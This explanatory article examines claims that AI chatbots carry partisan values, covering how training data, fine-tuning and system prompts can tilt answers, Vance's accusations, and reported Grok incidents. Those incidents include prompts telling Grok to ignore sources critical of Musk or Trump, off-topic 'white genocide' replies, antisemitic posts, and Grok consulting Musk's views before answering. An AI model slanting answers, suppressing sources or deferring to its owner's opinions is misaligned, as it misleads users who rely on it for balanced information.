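# Partisan values in AI: the political claims, and whether training data and training choices make models lean

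## How a chatbot is trained and where political values can enter

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on large language models, programs that learn to write by processing enormous collections of text. People ask them about taxes, immigration and elections, and American politicians now argue over whose politics the answers reflect. At Samford University in Alabama on December 1, 2026, Vice President JD Vance said that the makers of nearly every powerful model are secular and progressive and "will embed their worldview into every search, every chat", according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). He allowed one possible exception, Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, replied that Musk is the one person who has been caught doing this. In letters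 to AI companies, Senator Markey's office makes the same complaint from the Democratic side and quotes a statement by Grok that its developer had tried to train it to appeal to the right. AI scholars told Michigan Public (2025) that they had seen no proof that the makers of any major chatbot designed it to give liberal answers.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the government should raise the minimum wage. A higher minimum raises pay for people who keep their jobs and may put others out of work, and economists disagree about the size of each effect. A chatbot can favour one side without saying anything false, through which effect it puts first or which studies it mentions. Many decisions made in building the chatbot shape that answer. Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold* (2024) argued that each step of building a model forces its creators to choose whose values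 it will respect, and that often only the creators know what they chose.

Commercial developers publish little about those choices. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute, publishes nearly all of them for its Olmo models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the training text, the code and partly trained versions of the model along with the finished one. Olmo 3 is small compared with the leading commercial systems, but its training follows the usual order of steps, so it is a good example to follow.

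### From web pages to a base model

The Olmo team began with 104 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive, containing 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed about 85 percent of them, dropping spam and adult sites on a blocklist, pages that were too short or too long, and everything not in English. The team then removed duplicates, leaving 9.7 billion documents. No rule at this stage depends on whether a page supports or opposes the minimum wage. These steps can still shift the balance of political views, because an English-only filter discards most of what French or Brazilian writers have argued on the subject, and removing duplicates reduces a press release reprinted by a hundred local papers to about one copy.

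Next, one small program assigned each web page to one of 24 topics, including politics, and another scored its quality. The second program learned to score quality from examples of good text, mostly chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, and examples of bad text, which were a sample of ordinary web text. A page that calmly explains the minimum wage would probably score above a furious union leaflet or the transcript of a talk-radio monologue. If calm explanations tend to lean one way politically, the scoring tilts the training text the same way, even if the engineers never thought about politics.

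The team also chose how much of each topic to include. It trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them on mathematics, code and question answering, and used the results to predict which mixture would do best. That mixture had a far larger share of science and software pages than the raw web does. Within each topic, the team repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times and dropped the worst. So the share of political writing in Olmo's training data depended on tests that did not measure political balance. The final mix contained 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with 76 percent from web pages and about 14 percent from academic documents.

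Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, uses this text to teach the model to predict the next token. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, minimising the sum of −log p(next token | the text before it) over the whole collection. After "Raising the minimum wage would", the model learns to give "help", "cost" and "reduce" probabilities that roughly match how often each word followed in similar passages. Engineers make few new political choices at this stage, and any politics the model absorbs comes from the documents.

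Olmo then went through a shorter training stage, which its makers call midtraining, on 100 billion tokens of richer material. Some of this material came from other AI models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned discussions from academically relevant Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions. Political content could also enter here, through the choice of forums or the way OpenAI's model rewrote the discussions.

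The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given the minimum-wage question, it might produce an opinion column, an argument between forum users or five more exam questions. It can write from either side's point of view, depending on how the text it is given begins.

### From base model to assistant

Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example conversations that show the answers the developer wants. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused Olmo 3's procedure, lists 2.1 million such examples, about 300,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats. Staff, hired contractors or another model may write the examples, and whoever writes or selects them decides whether a good reply on the minimum wage gives a verdict,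 surveys the evidence or politely declines to take sides. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) puts this material at only 3 gigabytes, compared with 4.05 terabytes for Olmo's pre-training text.

The next stage is preference tuning, in which the developer trains the model on judgements about which of two answers is better. In the classic version, people make these judgements, and the developer uses them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r. The developer assumes that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A opens with the pay of low-wage workers, B opens with the jobs that employers may cut, and raters pick A in 60 comparisons out of 100, then A's score is higher than B's by ln(60/40), or about 0.4.

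The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. If the penalty has weight β, the optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), where the gap is A's score minus B's. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that started out giving the two answers equally often would end up giving A about 98 times in 100. Real training runs may stop well short of the optimum. Even so, a mild majority preference among raters can lead the chatbot to give the same answer almost every time. The developer also writes the raters' instructions, which can shift their preference in either direction.

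Olmo's makers used direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Alignment Pretraining* reports 150,000 pairs. A final round of reinforcement learning then rewarded the model largely on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, which seldom involve political questions.

Many developers also write a model specification, a statement of how the model should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are the best-known examples. A specification can guide the people who write example answers and rate pairs of answers, or another model can apply its principles and do the rating. The developer's own staff usually write the specification, and its general wording leaves them much to decide. Axios gave the example of a chatbot trained to "respect human life". Someone still has to decide how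 it should answer a question about abortion. Similarly, if the rule is to present contested questions fairly, someone has to decide whether the effect of a minimum wage on employment is contested or settled by research. Published specifications can also serve as evidence of what a developer intended.

### What developers add to the finished model

After training, the developer can still steer answers with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation and usually hidden from the user. One line telling the model to present both sides of political disputes, or to stress the burden on small businesses, would immediately change the minimum-wage answer. A product team can add such a line without changing the training data. But the method is imprecise. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reports that when Meta and Google tried to counteract bias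 this way, their systems drew Black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. The software selects a few pages and gives their text to the model, which uses it to write the reply. If the top pages on the minimum wage come from a restaurant owners' association, the reply will tend to reflect the association's emphasis; pages from a trade union's research office would shift it towards the union's. The search engine ranks the pages and the developer decides which sites to trust, so both influence what the model receives. Experts told Michigan Public that an answer's slant can depend on which part of the internet the system is summarising, or on how the user framed the question.

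### What "recipe level" means

"Recipe level" describes the earlier steps, which cover everything a developer does to a model through training data and training method, as opposed to instructions or filters added to the finished product. Ettinger and colleagues use "recipe" in this sense for the data and method of each stage, including pre-training and post-training. A model specification is part of the recipe when it shapes training examples or ratings, but not when the developer only pastes it into the system prompt.

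A political value that enters through training is spread across billions of numbers, so nobody can find it by reading. A system prompt is a page of ordinary English that an employee can read and that outsiders sometimes trick the chatbot into revealing. *How to Prevent Woke AI*, a series of essays by a critic of progressive slant in AI, rates each step by how easily a developer could tilt it and how easily insiders (people with full access to the system) and outsiders (users or independent testers) could trace or repair the tilt.

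| Step | Ease of tilting | Insider can trace it | Outsider can trace it | Developer can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and filtering data | Moderate | Low | Low to impossible | Low |
| Pre-training | Moderate | Low | Low to impossible | Low |
| Fine-tuning and preference tuning | High | Moderate to high | Low | Moderate |
| System prompt | High | High | Moderate to low | High |
| Filters on finished answers | High | High | High to moderate | High |

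The author admits that the ratings rest largely on intuition. Olmo's training times support the last column. Its 32-billion-parameter version needed about 47 days of base-model training, most of them on 1,024 specialised chips, and about nine days of post-training. A developer who wanted to completely undo a choice of documents would have to repeat the 47 days of training, while a bad line in a system prompt takes minutes to delete. Later training may hide what the model learned from the documents without necessarily removing it.

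The low marks for tracing are largely due to secrecy. Ceron and colleagues could sample Olmo's training documents and classify their politics because the Allen Institute had published them. Nobody outside the company can do that for most commercial models. Vaibhav Srivastav of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told Axios that there is little public information about post-training beyond anecdotes.

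*How to Prevent Woke AI* concludes that most of the risk of deliberate manipulation lies after training, where a developer can predict the result, rather than in the training data recipe. Throwing out documents is a clumsy way to change a model's opinions, and it also removes useful text. Users may also be able to get around the tilt easily. If the training text contains only a few arguments against a higher minimum wage, a user who asks for them will often still get them, unless a later step blocks the answer.

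### A lean, a stance and even-handedness

A stance is support for or opposition to one stated policy. Ceron and colleagues prefer the word to "bias", which readers tend to take as a fault that needs correcting, and they treat consistency as part of the definition. They put 239 statements from European voting-advice websites to each model, in 72 wordings and 30 times per wording, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. They then average the answers on a policy to get a score between −1 and 1. If a model agreed that the government should raise the minimum wage, and agreed just as readily that it should not, it would score near 0 and so have no stance. For documents, they use (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of texts that support a policy and O is the number that oppose it. Seventy supporting texts and thirty opposing ones give a score of 0.4.

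The repetition matters because a screenshot of one answer is weak evidence of a model's political leaning. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gave opposite responses to two survey items on government assistance because the items framed the subject differently.

A political lean is a broader, consistent tendency to favour one side's positions or arguments across issues. Support for a higher minimum wage is not a lean by itself, since many voters combine it with strict views on immigration.

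Even-handedness concerns how a model treats its users. Two users ask for a newspaper column, one for raising the minimum wage and one against. An even-handed model writes both with equal skill and willingness, whatever opinion it would give if asked. A model that declines to state any opinion can still fail this test, for instance by attaching warnings to only one of the columns.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes a related standard, "maximum equal approval", for a single answer that has to serve everybody. Researchers ask people on each side whether each possible answer fairly represents their view, then choose the one with the highest approval that all sides can reach together. If 80 percent of supporters of a higher minimum wage and 40 percent of opponents approve of one draft, while 65 percent of supporters and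 62 percent of opponents approve of another, researchers choose the second draft.

### Four claims inside one

The accusation that a company has built its politics into a chatbot combines four claims, and people often treat evidence for one as proof of the others.

The simplest claim is that models lean politically. Testing their answers could settle this question between *How to Prevent Woke AI* and its opponents, and would require no knowledge of how the models were trained. *PoliticsBench* (2026), for example, placed seven of eight models left of centre.

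Evidence that a model leans politically does not show that training caused the lean. A slanted answer about the minimum wage might come from the system prompt or from pages returned by a search rather than from training. To show that training is the cause, researchers have to compare versions of a model before and after a given training stage, or change the training data and see whether the answers change too.

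A model's political lean may not match what anyone intended. The quality filter described above could tilt a model without anyone wanting it to, and an owner could order a change in a model's politics that training fails to produce. Test scores can't distinguish intended from unintended results, but internal instructions, rating guidelines and records of who changed what can.

The last claim is that slanted answers change what people think. A user may read a one-sided reply on the minimum wage without changing their mind, and a chatbot with no lean may persuade people if instructed to. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used the minimum wage as a test issue. In one comparison, a GPT model's estimated effect on a yes-or-no opinion measure was about 28 percentage points with one prompt and 6 with another, though the smaller estimate was too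 uncertain to distinguish from zero. These results come from attempts at persuasion, and an ordinary answer with a slight tilt may have much less effect.

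## The claim that progressive developers build their politics into AI

Vice President JD Vance made the most prominent recent version of this claim at Samford University, a private Christian college in Alabama, on December 1, 2026. ABC News' *Vance tells Republicans to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026) reports that Republicans had lost both houses of Congress a month earlier and that Vance was weighing a 2028 presidential run. He mainly urged the party to attend to people's economic worries. He also talked about AI, which he called "SI", for "super intelligence", the term President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to use. Vance's office posted the AI passage on X, and Molloy quotes from that post.

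Vance wished AI developers success and asked who the prosperity was for. He said people argue about what the machines can do when they should ask "who do they answer to?" According to webindia123, he called the makers of nearly every powerful model, with the possible exception of Elon Musk, "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". He said that "without accountability to the American people", they "will embed their worldview" in every answer and filter the information people see. His one example was a claim that Anthropic's Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. He ended by promising that no robot would take away Americans' right to speak freely. Zimmermann (2026), in *Vance warns of political bias in AI models*, put the threat to free speech in the headline.

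Vance did not distinguish between "embed" and "filter", but a company embeds a worldview during training and filters what the finished model produces. Anyone checking the accusation has to separate the two, because a filter is much easier to find and remove than an embedded worldview.

The free speech premise is more plausible as a claim about listening than about speaking. The constitutional guarantee restrains the government, and a slanted chatbot does not stop its user from saying anything. But people form opinions from what they read, and if most of them get what they read from a few chatbots, whoever trains those chatbots influences which arguments reach them. Vance seems to have had something like this in mind, since he said that AI would "supercharge the control of information".

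His premise about accountability is that American voters cannot remove or overrule the people who make these decisions. In the passages that webindia123 quotes, he names no law or agency that would change this. He is also wary of rules that the companies request. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he called their efforts to seek regulation a "Trojan horse".

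Vance exempted Musk without mentioning Musk's engineers, so by "creators" he seems to mean founders and chief executives. Others who make the claim blame programmers, who may vote differently from their bosses. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Why AI is so alert to racism* describes tech employees as unusually left-wing and their bosses as significantly more conservative. The exception for Musk weakens the charge a little, because users who distrust the other companies have at least one alternative.

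### How the claim developed

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by early 2023 conservatives were sharing screenshots in which it declined to write a poem praising Donald Trump but wrote one praising Joe Biden. They were objecting to a double standard in particular replies. Florida governor Ron DeSantis, who sought the Republican presidential nomination that year, complained of "more woke" training data. That accusation is broader, because training data could affect any answer the model gives.

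According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, the claim first drew wide public attention when Google's Gemini image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures of the American founders, setting off a conservative backlash. In 2024 The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, used a *New York Times* account of training to explain "how commercial chatbots end up being liberal". According to that account, most base models land near the political centre because they are trained on text from across the spectrum, and then change during fine-tuning.

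In 2025 the claim became government policy. Trump's first executive order on AI after returning to office called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", as quoted in *How to Prevent Woke AI*, and another order that July dealt with "woke AI" in federal purchasing. At an AI summit in Paris in February, Vance listed removing ideological bias among the administration's four priorities, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The Christian Post's *Vance warns AI being weaponized to 'rewrite history, surveil, censor speech'* reports that he also urged other countries to keep AI from becoming a tool of government-imposed censorship. The complaint at Samford was instead about censorship by private companies that were not accountable to the public.

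Between the two speeches, at a Bitcoin conference in Las Vegas in May 2025, Vance repeated a saying that cryptocurrency is a right-leaning technology and AI "a left-leaning or a communist technology". eWeek's *JD Vance at Bitcoin Event Weighs In On Whether AI Is Communist* reports that he acknowledged that the saying was oversimplified but still found truth in it. In *The Road to MechaHitler*, the economist Paul Krugman writes that Vance more or less endorsed the saying, but also quotes Vance's caveat that it "overstates things a little bit in both directions".

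Vance added that very smart right-wing people in tech tend to go into crypto, and very smart left-wing people tend to go into AI. If he is right, AI companies could end up with like-minded staff because of who applies, even if they never turned a conservative away. UnHerd (2025) also took the remark to mean that AI concentrates control because it depends on enormous stores of data, while crypto is supposed to disperse it. Conservatives now use both ideas, arguing that people with similar politics gather in one industry and that the industry gives a small number of them unusual reach.

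### Biased sources, biased staff or an organised left

People who make this claim agree that chatbots lean left but, often without noticing, disagree about why. *From tech wars to tech culture wars* (Koenig and Rone, 2026) distinguishes values that enter AI systems unintentionally, at various stages of their development and use, from values that businesses and governments shape on purpose. Conservatives have offered explanations of both kinds.

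Frank Filingeri, a telecommunications worker and freelance writer, blames AI's political slant on its training data in *The Algorithmic Tilt* (RealClearPolitics, 2026). He says models learn mostly from mainstream news outlets, elite universities, corporate press releases and online encyclopedias, all of which have moved towards "a single progressive worldview" over several decades. In his account, a model picks up their slant along with the facts and presents it to users as settled truth. He says the model cannot correct itself "because it knows no other reality".

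This version of the claim assumes very little, since it doesn't require anyone to intend the result. Quality filters like Olmo's also give it some support, because they probably favour encyclopedias and university pages. It is harder to say whether the sources are as uniform as Filingeri thinks. Most of Olmo's text came from web pages, which include both newspapers and hobby forums, so someone would have to classify the documents to find out. He probably also overstates the model's ignorance, since a base model can write from either side's point of view.

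Filingeri's least convincing claim is that this bias is a main driver of the growth of socialist ideas over the last decade. Chatbots have been in wide use for only about four of those years, so most of the effect would have to come from search engines, which he also accuses of bias. He offers no way to separate the effect of either from other possible causes, such as rents and wages.

Larry Ward, who runs the tech firm Market Rithm, blames the staff. "AI came to life during peak woke, during DEI", he says in Talk Radio 1190's *Biased Bots* (2026), referring to corporate diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. He adds that this "was the directive it was given". "Directive" implies that somebody gave an instruction, which is a much stronger accusation than Filingeri's and one that documents could confirm. Yet Ward also shares Filingeri's diagnosis, saying that AI only reflects what humans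 put into it and that a wider variety of sources would make it more objective. Adding conservative newspapers to the training text would not remove an instruction from staff to slant the model.

The Western Journal's account fits the staff version better. If base models start near the centre, the lean must come mainly from post-training, when staff and contractors decide what a good answer looks like, rather than from the documents. Filingeri and The Western Journal can't both be right about the main cause, although both could be partly right. But a base model with no consistent stance will also score near the centre, whatever it has absorbed, so post-training might bring out a lean that was already there.

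A third group of writers suspects coordination. In *Don't Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*, George Rasley, the editor of Conservative HQ, objects to making METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, a watchdog for the industry. He describes METR's people as globalists who believe in open borders and promote effective altruism, a philosophy of using reason and money to do the most good. He also cites *New York Post* reporting on potential conflicts of interest between METR and Anthropic. Others point to the Partnership on AI, an industry group. In *Tech giants form partnership to make AI woke*, one activist organisation told TheBlaze that the partnership's workshops showed companies working together to "rig AI to be woke".

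If true, this would be the most serious form of the claim, and it needs the most proof. Shared beliefs and overlapping careers are common in a small field and do not show that anyone agreed to slant answers. METR is also an unlikely source of slant because it evaluates models that other organisations have trained. Its staff's opinions on immigration could affect a chatbot's answers only indirectly, for instance if companies trained their models to satisfy METR's tests and those tests had political content. Filingeri rejects the idea of a conspiracy. He writes that the result "does not require a secret plot in a dark boardroom", because programmers, managers and fact checkers already share an outlook that the source documents also reflect.

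*How to Prevent Woke AI* gives staff politics hardly any role in its explanation. Companies want business clients and fear scandal, their safety teams prefer caution, and their lawyers worry about defamation suits. Activists, journalists and politicians pressure them in public, and officials may do so in private. Governments add rules on bias and require assessments before release; the essay reports more than 1,000 AI-related bills in American states between January 2025 and its publication that year. If this explanation is right, replacing the staff would change less than Ward expects, because a company full of conservatives would face most of the same pressures.

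The same essay defines "woke AI" narrowly, as a system that someone has deliberately manipulated so that its answers, on average, favour or exclude a political or cultural viewpoint. A model that merely mirrors its sources does not meet this definition, so Filingeri's whole complaint falls outside it. The term does cover systems deliberately slanted to the right, and the essay's clearest example is an incident involving Musk's Grok.

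These writers also want different things. Ward wants more viewpoints in the training data. The essay would accept a developer's values if the developer disclosed them and users could avoid or modify them. Rasley would trust AI more if there were a model whose highest values came from the Ten Commandments, the Bible, the Declaration of Independence and the Constitution. Such a model would meet the essay's definition of woke AI, but its makers would presumably disclose its values, and the essay mainly objects to concealment. Rasley mostly objects that the wrong side chose the values, while some critics object to any hidden slant.

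### The argument step by step

Put together, the statements of Vance, Ward and Filingeri make an argument that does not need a conspiracy:

1. A few companies make nearly all the powerful models.
2. The people who build those models share a progressive and secular outlook.
3. Building a model takes many choices that outsiders cannot see, and people tend to make such choices in line with their outlook.
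4. The finished models therefore favour progressive positions.
5. Very large numbers of people get information from these models, and the slant affects what they believe.
6. Neither voters nor customers can correct it.

The conclusion is that a small, like-minded group is gaining influence over public opinion that nobody granted it.

Like-minded staff can produce slanted training material without intending to, because people notice a slant more easily when it runs against their own views. As an invented example, suppose five employees review an answer that tilts left, and each reviewer who shares the tilt has a 10 percent chance of spotting it, while each who opposes it has a 50 percent chance. If all five share the tilt, nobody spots it 59 percent of the time. If two of the five oppose it, that falls to 18 percent. Over thousands of examples, the first team would produce noticeably more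 slanted training material than the second.

This is the best reason to care about how developers vote, but voting records and donations show only that developers had an opportunity to introduce bias. Their managers may have different politics and do not want to annoy half of their customers. A company can also write guidelines against slant or hire reviewers from both parties. Establishing whether anyone deliberately introduced bias requires evidence from the companies' own instructions and records.

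The step about hidden choices contains two causal claims, one about the text a model learns from and one about its later training. Experiments on pre-training data test the first claim, which Filingeri's version of the argument relies on. Comparisons of a model before and after its later training test the second, which the version that blames staff relies on. If the pre-training text turned out to cause most of the lean, the engineers' outlook would matter less than that of the journalists and academics whose writing they collected.

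Tests of deployed chatbots can show whether developers' biased choices lead to biased answers. If the models showed no lean, the staff's politics would matter little. But Vance predicted that without accountability, developers "will" embed their worldview, and a balanced chatbot in 2026 does not refute a prediction about later ones. This makes his warning harder to disprove, but it also means that present-day test scores alone can't support it. The warning also has to rest on the developers' motives and the lack of any check on them.

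The argument is urgent only if many people use AI. RealClearPolitics reports Filingeri as saying that younger generations rely almost entirely on algorithms for their news, and Ward expects everyone to come to rely on AI. Wide use doesn't establish influence, since people also read newspapers they disagree with. Experiments can test for influence by measuring people's opinions before and after they use a slanted chatbot. Even a small effect could matter if it pushed many millions of people the same way. The argument therefore also depends on how many companies build AI and how similar their staff are, because the slants of varied developers might partly cancel out across the population.

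The remaining claim is that nobody can correct the companies. Customers have some power, since they can switch. *How to Prevent Woke AI* points out that a chatbot, unlike a social network, does not become much more useful to a person when their friends join, so users lose little by leaving. But switching helps only if users can recognise the slant and the alternatives do not share it. Voters could act through Congress or the administration, but an official who decides which answers are biased gains some of the control over information that Vance himself, in Paris, warned governments would seek. Whether a rule could make developers answer to the public without giving that control to whoever holds office depends on what governments may require and what neutrality would mean in practice.

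### Why it differs from the fight over social media

Conservatives spent years accusing social media companies of hiding or removing their posts. Many of them think bias in AI is a different problem, although the complaints can sound similar. A social network moderates something a user has already written. If the company buries a post arguing against a vaccine mandate, the author still has the text and a reason to complain. With a chatbot, the slant can be in place before anyone asks a question. Talk Radio 1190 describes it as bias that developers have "built in", and Vance uses "embed" in the same sense.

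*How to Prevent Woke AI* distinguishes chatbots from social media by who supplies the content. A platform can promote chocolate ice cream over vanilla only if someone is posting about chocolate, whereas a chatbot's maker can have it bring up chocolate itself. In politics, this means that a developer could introduce an argument that no user had made, or leave one out without deleting anything. The remedies conservatives have proposed for social media, such as notice to the user and a right of appeal, would do little here because there would be no removed post to restore and no author to appeal.

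The essay considers chatbots better than social networks in one respect, which is that their restrictions are easier to see. A social network can quietly show a post to fewer people without telling its author, whereas a chatbot either answers or refuses, and the user can rephrase the request and try again as often as they like. That is a fair point about refusals such as the Trump poem. It is weaker for built-in slant, which may show only in which consideration an answer puts first or how warmly it describes it. Someone who asks a single question will seldom notice this, and trying again helps only a user who repeats matched questions from both sides and counts the results.

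## The claim that owners and officials on the right are steering AI

Vance's critics say he blames the wrong side. They argue that the clearest attempts to set a chatbot's politics have come from the right, through an owner who adjusts his model when he dislikes its answers and an administration that can use its purchasing power to pressure companies. Molloy, a media critic who answered Vance in *The New Republic*, called the complaint about liberal bias a "con". Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, had made a longer case in letters to the heads of companies including Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). The letters were dated July 23, 2025, the day Trump issued his order on "woke AI" in federal purchasing.

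Markey argues that Republicans "mistake fact-based outcomes for bias against conservatives". He compares chatbots with social networks, which he says penalise conservative users more often because those users share more misinformation. Unequal results don't prove that a rule is biased, but this argument helps only where someone can check the answer. It may explain why a chatbot's account of climate science annoys many Republicans, though it can't explain a chatbot's preference on the minimum wage, where the two sides partly disagree about what matters.

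His other argument would hold even if every chatbot leaned left. Many of these companies have federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars, he writes, so an order that demands some vague form of neutrality gives them a reason to avoid any answer that might upset the administration, even if nobody instructs them to. Filingeri's account of like-minded progressive staff also describes influence without instructions, but it comes from colleagues' opinions instead of a customer's money. Markey considers the order unconstitutional and asked the companies to fight it.

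His evidence about Grok, the model made by Musk's company xAI, is weak. He treats Grok's post that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right" as an admission. But a language model has no record of its own training. Its statements about its makers come from text it has learned or found, which could include speculation by users of X, the social network where Grok posts. *Is Your Chatbot Really 'Woke'?* (Becher, 2025) includes the rest of the sentence, in which Grok added that its "focus on truth over ideology" can frustrate people who expect full agreement. Taken at face value, the post describes an attempt that partly failed. xAI's own statements and prompts are much better evidence.

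### Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

Musk launched Grok in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Czopek, 2025). Most of the publicly known changes to Grok concern its system prompt.

In February 2025, users who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump did. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that Musk was not involved and that the company removed the line once users pointed it out. The instruction is well documented, but the account of how it got there comes only from xAI.

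On May 14, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. VentureBeat quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In one reply that Czopek quotes, Grok raised the subject but added that South African courts had called the genocide narrative "imagined". So the prompt had more control over what Grok talked about than over what it concluded. xAI promised to require review of future changes and, as IT-Online reports, to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

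In June, a user on X complained that Grok had called right-wing violence deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) compares this with a prompt from two months earlier, which only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. One user then shared an answer in which Grok said that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

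On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames. According to the technology news site The Decoder, xAI took it offline for a time and blamed an outdated instruction in the prompt, which had led Grok to copy the tone of posts on X. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Neither xAI nor Musk had asked for praise of Hitler, and nothing in the record suggests that anyone at xAI wanted it. The episode is better evidence of careless steering than of an intention to produce those posts.

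Grok 4 was released a day later and had a different problem. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports that it often looked up Musk's positions before replying, for example when a user asked whether people should colonise Mars. The Decoder noted that the official prompt didn't tell the model to do this, and did tell it to look for sources representing all parties on contentious topics. According to xAI, whose explanation Willison (2025) quotes on his programming blog, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, knowing that xAI had made it, searched for what the company or Musk had said.

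If that is right, an owner who posts constantly about politics can influence a chatbot without telling anyone to change it. The behaviour came from the trained model and its search tool together. xAI tried to stop it by adding a line to the prompt that required answers to come from Grok's own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. That change reduced the owner's influence, and people who describe every adjustment to Grok as a push to the right tend to leave it out.

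A smaller case shows the most direct link between Musk's opinion and one of Grok's answers. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok's answer for the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his best-known concerns.

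Grok's prompts are more open to inspection than most, but the published record has gaps. xAI partly blamed the July posts on a sentence about not being afraid to offend the politically correct, but Willison found that this sentence did not appear in the history of its published prompts. Reports from the following week also conflict. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that xAI restored the permission to be politically incorrect on July 15, while BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that the company removed it. Both may be correct, because xAI's repository covers both the chat assistant and the bot that replies on X.

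### What happened to Grok's answers

*The New York Times* tested whether these prompts changed Grok's answers. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. The Decoder reports that answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right by the July 11 version, especially on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that its answers on social issues had moved further left.

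Changing only the prompt is a good way to isolate its effect. The reporters also tried a business version that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. So in mid-2025 the rightward slant in the public Grok seems to have come mostly from a page of instructions. If xAI had also tried to train Grok to the right, as Markey believed, the training had little effect. The leftward movement on social questions also suggests that Musk's control was limited, since he presumably did not want it.

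A later study suggests that Grok changed again. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same scripted conversations. The scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked about abortion, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Another model scored each reply from 0 (strongly anti-abortion) to 10 (strongly in favour of legal abortion).

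When Grok 3 took a position, its answers roughly matched the user's politics. On a scale where higher scores are more liberal, it averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 no longer matched the views of liberals, who got averages between 3.9 and 4.7 depending on the question. Strong conservatives still got answers close to their own view, at 0.83. The newer version did not move right with everyone, since moderate conservatives got 3.58, compared with 1.9 from Grok 3.

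Grok 3 seldom took a position, so its averages are shaky. The figure for strong conservatives comes from only two answers, both scored 0. If refusals count as 5, the middle of the scale, the overall averages are 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, a difference few people would notice. Timoneda could not tell from outside the company whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect. The comparison is also between two whole releases, so training and instructions may both have contributed.

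### Musk's plan to rewrite the training data

Musk has also proposed going much further than a new prompt, by rewriting Grok's training data. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) quotes his announcement that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain Grok on the result. He complained that any model trained on uncorrected data contains "far too much garbage". He also asked X users for "divisive facts", meaning statements that are politically incorrect but true, and Czopek reports that he planned to train Grok on them. The replies included Holocaust denial and the claim that second-hand smoke does not exist, but they don't show what xAI used.

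Musk is openly proposing to set values at the recipe level. Like Filingeri, he blames the sources, but he proposes to rewrite them. Grok would read each document and write a corrected version, and a new model would then learn to predict the corrected text. Developers commonly use models to rewrite training text, as Olmo's makers did. Musk wants to add a judgement about which statements are true and apply it to all the text.

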